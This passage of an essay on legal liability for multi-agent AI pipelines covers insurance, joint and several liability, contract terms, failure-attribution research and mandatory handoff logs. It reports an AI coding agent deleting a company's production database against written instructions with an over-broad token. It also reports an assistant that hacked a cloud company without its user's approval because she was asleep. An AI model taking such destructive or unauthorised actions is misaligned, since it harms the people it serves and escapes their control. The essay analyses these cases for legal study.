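If the insurer cannot see how careful S is, insurance gives S even less reason to be careful, because S pays the same premium whether or not it takes care and has less of its own money at risk. An insurer could probably observe a payments agent better than a driver, since it could test the agent on thousands of invented invoices. But the test results would be of little use if S changed the model the following week.

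The law could instead require S to have a minimum amount of money before it offers the service. This would keep out some small suppliers whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell finds that the best minimum is therefore always lower than the possible harm. Compulsory insurance can also exclude useful suppliers that cannot afford the premium.

### Should the richest company pay?

Shavell also considers extending liability to a party connected to the company that caused the harm. He expects this to reduce accidents if that party has assets of its own and can control the company's conduct. O may meet both conditions. It can keep S off its orchestrator's list of suppliers until S runs the check.

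O also has a reason to do so. In the example, O expects to bear $500,000 of any loss under several-only liability, so a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $5,000 to it. Under joint and several liability, the same reduction is worth $7,000 if O bears the shortfall. Either way, O would gain by paying for S's $2,000 check itself. The choice of rule changes O's decision only for checks that cost between $5,000 and $7,000, so it matters more for compensating the firm than for preventing the accident.

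However, joint and several liability applies only to companies that are already liable, so it does not make O pay if O was careful. To give a careful O a stake in S's behaviour, the law would need something like vicarious liability or a non-delegable duty.

Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, argues for putting the whole penalty on the company that does the hiring. Pommey shows that the division of a penalty between a company and the people it hires matters if the hired party might be unable to pay. Earlier economists had concluded that the division makes no difference, because the two sides can shift the penalty between themselves by contract. If the law charges S $300,000 of a $1,000,000 penalty and S has only $100,000, O pays $700,000 and S pays $100,000, for a total of $800,000. Charging O the full amount gives O the strongest reason to write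 a contract that rewards S for avoiding accidents.

Pommey's model differs from O's situation in that the hirer offers the hired party a contract designed to make it careful, while O's orchestrator may accept whatever terms S publishes. Pommey also assumes a regulator that wants as few accidents as possible, whatever the precautions cost. When the hired party has most of the bargaining power, charging the hirer for the whole loss can lead to precautions that cost more than they are worth. When both partners might be unable to pay, the best division in the model is close to equal, with somewhat more on the richer partner.

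The most obvious objection to making a rich company cover a poor one's share is that it is unfair. If O had also gone bankrupt with nothing, joint and several liability would make the wholesaler pay $900,000 for 20 per cent of the fault. Many American states have limited the rule for this reason, often by applying it only to defendants above some threshold of fault. The argument for the rule is that somebody has to bear the shortfall, and the firm was not at fault at all. That seems to me a good reason to charge the careless companies rather than the firm, but it does not justify charging a careful company.

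That last qualification matters because the richest company may have had little to do with the accident. In the wholesaler's pipeline, the richest company is probably M, which trained the orchestrator's model. M could easily pay $1,000,000, but it cannot make S check bank accounts. Holding M liable would compensate the firm and raise the price of the model for everybody, including customers who never use it to move money.

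Rich companies can also rearrange their business. Pommey cites evidence from 1990 that when an input was risky to make, large firms preferred to buy it from small firms with few assets. O might similarly put its orchestrator into a subsidiary that owns little, or it might stop working with small suppliers, even careful ones. Both responses are less likely if S has to carry insurance, because O would then have less to fear from S's mistakes. A legislature that wants the firm to recover in full would therefore do better to combine compulsory insurance for suppliers like S with joint and several liability among the companies at fault, and to spread any remaining shortfall according to fault.

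### What contracts can and cannot change

Companies can agree to divide the loss differently among themselves. Suppose O's terms require the wholesaler to indemnify O for any claim by an outsider, and a court enforces the clause. The firm collects $1,000,000 from O. O gets $100,000 from S and the other $900,000 from the wholesaler, which was only 20 per cent at fault.

The firm never agreed to those terms, so it can still collect from O. O can then claim the indemnity from the wholesaler, but O bears any part the wholesaler cannot pay.

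Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms even between the parties. In *Bisso v. Inland Waterways* (1955), the towboat *Cairo* was taking the oil barge *Bisso*, which had no engine, steering or crew, up the Mississippi. The *Cairo*'s crew carelessly let the barge hit a bridge pier, and it sank. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the towing contract's terms that the barge moved at its own "sole risk" and that the towboat's crew became the barge's "servants" during the job.

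The U.S. Supreme Court struck down both clauses. Justice Black wrote that a towing company should not escape all liability for its own negligence, because making careless people pay discourages carelessness, and because customers who need a service should not have to accept harsh terms from a company powerful enough to impose them. He gave the example of an English port where ships had to use the port authority's tugs. Shipowners could get a tug only by agreeing to pay for any damage its crew carelessly caused, and one shipowner had to pay for damage to the tug itself.

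The clause about servants failed because it was a fiction: the towing company had hired, paid and controlled the crew throughout. Black distinguished an earlier case, *Sun Oil*, in which the Court had upheld a clause covering a tug captain who went aboard to pilot a ship moving under its own power. Pilots traditionally work with great independence, and that clause did not excuse the tug company from liability for all of its employees' negligence.

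Justice Frankfurter, who dissented with two others, thought tug and barge owners should be free to make their own bargains unless there was an overriding public interest. Justice Douglas agreed with the majority but admitted the Court knew little about the economics of the tug business. He thought it might be fairer to let tug companies shift the risk to their customers if the customers could bear it more easily.

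*Bisso* would help the wholesaler more than the firm, because the barge's owner was the towing company's own customer. Its rule is also one of admiralty law, and American courts often let businesses limit their liability for ordinary negligence in other kinds of contract. Black's worry about bargaining power may still apply to AI, because a customer's choice among several AI suppliers does not help much if they all offer similar terms.

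Many of the terms are similar. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, even for negligence, and the terms exclude liability for lost profits and lost data. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output. Anthropic promises to cover outsiders' claims against the customer only if they concern intellectual property.

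Loyal Agents, a collection of AI companies' terms, records that Google's general consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees. It also quotes a clause from OpenAI's business terms under which OpenAI and its customer are independent contractors and not each other's agents. As with the clause about servants in *Bisso*, a court would give this label little weight if the facts contradicted it. Cognition, a coding-agent company, makes customers responsible in its *Enterprise Terms of Service* for all uses of the service that result from their access to it.

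Suppose M used terms like Anthropic's, and O had paid M $60,000 over the past year. If a defect in M's model contributed to the accident, O could claim at most $60,000 from M under their contract. The cap would not bind the firm, which could sue M in tort for the whole loss if it could prove that M was careless. It is less clear whether O could pay the firm and then claim contribution from M beyond the cap. M would point out that the cap covers any damages related to the contract, including in tort. O would reply that it was only asking M to pay its share of a debt to the firm. If M won, the firm's choice of defendant would again decide who bore the loss.

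IMDA's group noted that if every supplier disclaims responsibility, the risk ends up with the last customer, who probably understands it least. The group asked whether there should be a point beyond which suppliers cannot disclaim responsibility, but did not settle on one. Some countries, including Singapore, already limit unfair exclusions of liability by statute. As an example of a more useful contract term, the group described a company whose purchasing agent buys goods unsupervised and whose staff review the purchases weekly. That company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week.

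### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Several companies could have prevented the accidental deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway hosted the database.

The company's founder describes what happened in a post from the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the storage volume that held the database. It used an access token that Crane had created to manage web domains, and he did not know that the token could also delete live data. The request went through without any confirmation. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had a record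 of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's explanation, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's in places. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed but that Railway's design had not made the right choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion request sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway also kept backups elsewhere and recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane had announced the recovery by 27 April.

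The remaining losses probably came from a chaotic weekend. Suppose one car rental business lost $10,000 and a court found PocketOS 40 per cent at fault, Railway 40 per cent and Anysphere 20 per cent. (The percentages are invented.) Under joint and several liability, the rental business could collect the full $10,000 from Railway, which could then claim $4,000 from PocketOS and $2,000 from Anysphere.

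Each company's share would be open to dispute. PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway. But Crane says he would never have stored the token if Railway had warned him what it could do. Railway carried out a valid request, rather like a helper tug obeying an order, but it had already built a 48-hour delay for people and had not extended it to programs. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published by Railway, records that it extended the delay within about a week, which suggests that the precaution was fairly easy to add. But American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later safety improvement to prove carelessness, so the other companies would need other evidence that Railway should have acted sooner.

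Anysphere had advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying live systems. Its defence would rely partly on its *Terms of Service*, under which a customer who allows automatic code execution assumes all the risks, including data loss. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that since June 2025 the terms have also made users bear all the risks of relying on the tool's suggestions. If PocketOS had accepted those terms and a court enforced them, PocketOS might have to bear Anysphere's $2,000 as well as its own $4,000. The rental business had not accepted them, so it could still bring its own claim against Anysphere.

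Anthropic's share is the hardest to judge. Its model deleted the volume against written instructions, but Anthropic did not control the token, the missing delay or how Cursor ran commands. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model developer's responsibility for a later post. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, lists Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers of the system and PocketOS as its deployer, and includes Railway's software only among the systems implicated.

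A court might never apply these percentages to a rental business's claim. The business lost mainly money, so the court might hold that Railway, Anysphere and Anthropic owed it no duty of care. The business would then have to claim under its contract with PocketOS, and PocketOS would have to recover what it could from its own suppliers, subject to their terms. Crane describes PocketOS as a small business, so enough claims could have exhausted its money before any of the bigger companies paid.

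This accident involved several companies but only one AI agent, so it does not test any rule about agents that direct one another. Crane and Abdelwahab published the same deletion command, and nobody disputed which agent had sent it.

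## Proving which agent directed which

Nobody disputed which agent sent the deletion command at PocketOS, but the source of a command may be the main dispute when several companies' agents work on one task. Whether a court applies the dominant mind rule, agency law or ordinary negligence, it needs to know who instructed whom. The firm that lost $1,000,000 starts with little evidence beyond a bank statement.

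### What the firm has to show

| | What the firm must show | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | The orchestrator put the firm on the list. To hold S liable too, its agent had enough information to notice the mismatch | The list as O sent it and as S received it, with any names attached, and the orchestrator's matching rule |
| Case B | The list was correct and the payments agent added an account | The list, the permissions that came with it, and the debits that S's agent requested |
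| Case C | Two companies used "customer number" for different things | The number at each handoff, what the tool returned, and the manuals in force that day |

In every case the firm must also show which company operated each agent and which version ran. Suppose O corrected its matching rule the day after the debit. Its engineers could truthfully testify that the orchestrator compares tax numbers as well as names, and the firm would need a record of the old version to show that it didn't compare tax numbers at the time of the debit.

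No one company has all of this. O has the list that its orchestrator sent. S has the list that its agent received and the steps the agent then took, which O cannot see under A2A. T has the lookups, and the wholesaler has its own settings. Two companies hold a copy of each message, so if O's copy matches S's, neither can easily deny what the orchestrator asked for.

The parties may still argue about what a message meant. The court in the Marseilles case knew what Captain Ice had said over the radio, but still needed a trial to decide whether he had told anyone to raise the gates. A brief that one agent gives another in ordinary language can be just as unclear.

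### Can software find the mistake?

A run may contain hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried using AI models to read them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of AI agents. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive error", the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours in all, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

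The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent at fault and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Reading step by step worked best for naming the exact step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to zero.

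Those scores are now out of date. The best 2026 results on the same runs appear to be those in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of runs and the right step in 52.7 per cent. The method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces each suspected mistake back to its source and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent fetched a table of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared two rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered that the rankings shared five films when they shared six. The method correctly picked step 16 as the source of the error, because the table fetched at step 12 was right.

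Failures are much harder to trace in longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps each. Their method found the exact step in 24.1 per cent of them and the responsible role in 51.1 per cent. Always naming the role most often to blame in that kind of task would have identified the right role in 40.3 per cent. Naming an agent is easier than naming a step because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a tool can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent if the same agent acted at both.

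Some published scores are far higher, but they come from runs in which researchers had planted the error. The method developed in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 90.9 per cent of planted errors and 27.1 per cent of errors that arose naturally in another set of runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop, from 91.4 per cent on planted errors to 45.4 and 33.3 per cent on the two parts of the 2025 collection.

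*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a likely reason. In one group of runs, planting an error also stopped the agent from recording any further reasoning. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning found 99.7 per cent of the errors, regardless of what the text said. Models trained on those runs did at least as well as the rule, but their accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added some reasoning after the error. A lawyer offered a tracing tool with 90 per cent accuracy should therefore ask what its makers tested it on.

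An investigator of a wrong debit has a big advantage over these tools because the account number is known, and a nine-digit number is probably easier to follow through a log than a mistaken idea about films. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses this sort of clue. Its method starts from the final result and works back through the handoffs, and through names and numbers that recur in different agents' messages. With the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, it identified the right agent in 69.6 per cent of the 2025 runs and the right step in 46.2 per cent. On the long runs it found the right step in 23.6 per cent, no better than earlier work, but it used less than half as much text as reading each log once in full.

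All of this depends on what the log contains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs of only each agent's outputs with logs that also included the instructions and background it had received and its configuration. With the fuller logs, the share of steps that a tracing tool identified rose from 17 to 30 per cent. The researchers also judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21 per cent of the 2025 failures from outputs alone. If S records the debits but not the list it received, the firm lacks the more important part of the evidence.

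### A failed step is not a liable company

A civil claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. A tool that is right 72.3 per cent of the time may not meet that standard in a particular case, because the figure is an average over 184 runs and the tool could do much worse on a pipeline unlike the ones tested. An expert could better use it to choose which part of the log to read first. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the mistake in 71.7 per cent of runs.

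Even a perfect tool would not settle the legal question. These researchers wanted to know why a system had failed its own user, but the outside firm was not a user of any of the systems. In Case B, the wholesaler asked the pipeline to collect money and it collected an extra $1,000,000, which a careless evaluator might count as a success.

Researchers also have to decide which agent to blame when one makes a mistake and another passes it on, and their rules differ. *LongRCA Bench* treats the instruction as the root cause if it already contained the error and the recipient merely carried it out. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch such errors and it missed one. In Case A, the orchestrator would be at fault under the first rule, and the payments agent would be at fault under the second if checking names was part of its job. Each rule picks one culprit because a programmer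 wants to know what to repair, but a court can hold both O and S liable.

Experts disagree even when they apply the same rule. Pairs of annotators for *LongRCA Bench* chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark 289 runs, and they disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. The paper considers many of these disagreements reasonable. In its example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web before writing any code and so treats the early coding as the mistake, while another sees nothing wrong with it. O and S could therefore each hire an honest expert and get opposite answers.

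The log also starts too late to show how O's matching rule was written. It can show the rule at work, but the firm needs design documents and test results to show that an engineer wrote it carelessly. The model inside the orchestrator may be even harder to investigate. Some members of IMDA's group thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to pinpoint what had gone wrong in a trained model, because its behaviour depends on the quantity and quality of its training data as well as its code.

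Case C is the worst case for these tools. They are built on the assumption that every failed run contains a mistaken step, so they would probably flag one even though each component did what its supplier had promised. A court that relied on that result could make an innocent company pay.

### Asking the agent why it did it

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and anyone can ask an agent for an explanation afterwards. PocketOS's founder asked for one and published the reply as a written confession.

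An explanation that an agent gives after acting is weak evidence of why it acted. The model produces a plausible account from the text it is given, whether or not that account is true. Reasoning the agent wrote before acting is better evidence because it could have influenced the act. But IMDA warns that this text is not a direct trace of how the model reached its decision and may leave out steps that mattered. Methods that examine the model's internal workings may be more reliable, but they would make a trial longer and more expensive.

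The logged reasoning can still help locate the faulty step. When Xu and Gao removed it from their logs, GPT-4.1's success at finding that step fell from 58.8 per cent to about 15 per cent. The errors were planted, though, and may be more obvious in the reasoning than natural ones.

An agent's written reasoning can also help rule out a defence. In IMDA's example of the assistant that hacked a cloud company, the agent noted in its reasoning that Alice wanted it to ask first, but went ahead with the hack because she was asleep. If that text is accurate, the system's supplier can hardly argue that a more careful instruction from Alice would have made a difference.

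A judge could watch Captain Ice answer questions and decide whether to believe him. Cross-examining a payments agent would be pointless, but S can rerun the same afternoon with it, which nobody could do with Ice. Suppose an expert gives S's agent the original list 1,000 times, and it adds the firm's account in 40 of those runs but never does so with a narrower permission. That is good evidence that the permission mattered, and it does not depend on the agent's explanation of its own actions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rerunning parts of a task modestly raised the share of steps identified, from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The test works only if S has kept that version of the agent and the bank data it received.

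Which agent directed the other depends on what the orchestrator sent and what the payments agent was free to decide. The messages and permissions are better evidence of both than an account of why the agent acted, which the firm does not need for most purposes.

### A compulsory record of each handoff

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record whenever one AI agent passes work to another. The record would include which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. She also wants every agent to carry a verifiable identity linked to a developer, because even a perfect log is not much use if it leads to an agent nobody can trace.

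Companies do not yet seem able to prove which agent directed which. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 43 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared accounts and 31 per cent let them use a person's identity. In another survey, 26 per cent of business leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Companies that sell security products paid for most of this research, so the figures may exaggerate the problem.

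Much of the technology exists or is on its way. As of June 2026, according to Srinivasan, the position was this:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, had announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, with agent identity as a core research priority. Its concept paper on the subject considers how to adapt existing identity standards to groups of agents.
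- A2A and the Model Context Protocol already defined how agents communicate across companies.
- OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, had published one for recording agents' actions and tool calls along a whole chain.
- A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium was working on open standards for identifying and finding agents.

What was missing, she argues, was any legal duty to use these tools.

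Her list of contents would settle the basic facts of Case A, but the other cases need additions. In Case B, the firm would see a correct list go in and an extra debit come out, but not the permission that allowed the debit, so the record should include permissions. In Case C, it would see a number pass from one company to another with no sign that they understood it differently. Recording each agent's version would help the firm find the right manual. The agent's identity should also include the company operating it, which may not be the one that built it.

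The record has to be somewhere the agent cannot alter it. At PocketOS, a log on the deleted storage volume would have gone too.

Cost is a fairly weak objection to all this. Storing messages is cheap, and O and S probably keep many of them already to find faults in their products. Reading them is expensive, as the experts' 84 hours suggest, but it is necessary only after an accident.

Privacy is a better objection. The instructions and background that make a log useful also contain names, debts and bank details, so a wholesaler that kept them all for years would create a new target for thieves. One compromise is to keep the full text for a limited time, perhaps a year, and to lodge a digital fingerprint of each message with an outside body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the message, but anyone who later has the text can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed it. A victim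 who discovered the loss after two years would still be unable to prove what the messages said, because the wholesaler would have deleted the text.

A handoff record contains only what one company sent another, so O can't object on trade-secret grounds that it would reveal the list to S. S has a stronger trade-secret case for protecting its agent's internal instructions and code, and the members of IMDA's group expected claimants to have difficulty getting them. A court could let an independent expert examine this material in confidence. In Case B the firm might not need it, because comparing the debits with the list already shows that S's agent departed from the list.

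### When nobody kept the record

A legislature could instead let companies choose which records to keep, but place the burden of proof on a company that could have kept a record and has none. IMDA's group discussed presumptions of this kind as an alternative to strict liability. Some members doubted that AI agents required anything new, since claimants have always had trouble proving fault and courts have adapted. Others thought the imbalance of information was unprecedented.

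Existing law offers partial precedents for dealing with missing evidence. When nobody knew who had badly soldered a car's brake line, the California Supreme Court required the owner to show that no one who had worked on the brakes was negligent. The EU's product directive lets a court presume a defect if a defendant withholds evidence, but a business that has lost money cannot benefit from this presumption.

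Suppose O's pipelines cause ten accidents of $1,000,000 each, and full records would show that O was at fault in six. If victims lose whenever the records are missing, O pays $6,000,000 with records and nothing without them, so it has a strong reason not to keep any. If a court instead presumes that O was at fault whenever the records are missing, O pays $10,000,000 without them and $6,000,000 with them, so it keeps them. It also gains nothing by deleting a record that shows its fault, because it would have to pay either way.

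The danger is that companies will change how their role appears instead of what they record. In the towage cases, the effect of missing testimony depended on a vessel's role. A tug captain's silence counted against the ship in *The Delta Pride*, which the court presumed to be in control, but not against the helper tug in Montreal. If the burden fell only on the company in command, O would want to be treated as a helper. It could call its orchestrator a "router" and have it send S a vague goal instead of a list, so that S's agent seemed to make the decisions. Courts can disregard a label, as the Supreme Court did in *Bisso*, but sending a vague goal would actually change how the system works, and would probably be dangerous. O might also stop having its own staff approve large debits, since their approvals would be evidence of command.

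So the burden should not depend on who was in command. Each company could be responsible for recording the messages its own agents sent and received, along with the permissions they gave or used. O would then gain nothing by looking passive, and if it had no copy of the list, a court would probably accept S's. Both companies might prefer to have no record if it would show that both were careless, but under this rule a court could presume fault against both.

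The presumption should be rebuttable, because servers fail and honest companies lose data. O could rebut it by showing that it had a sound record-keeping system and that something outside its control destroyed the missing record. The presumption should also cover only the facts that the record would have shown. If O has lost the list, a court can presume that the firm was on it, but O should still be free to prove that its matching rule was careful.

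A presumption may matter little to S, which has only $100,000 to lose. A compulsory record works better against such a company because O can enforce it during the run. O's orchestrator could refuse to send the list until S's agent identified its operator and version, and could keep a signed receipt for what it sent.
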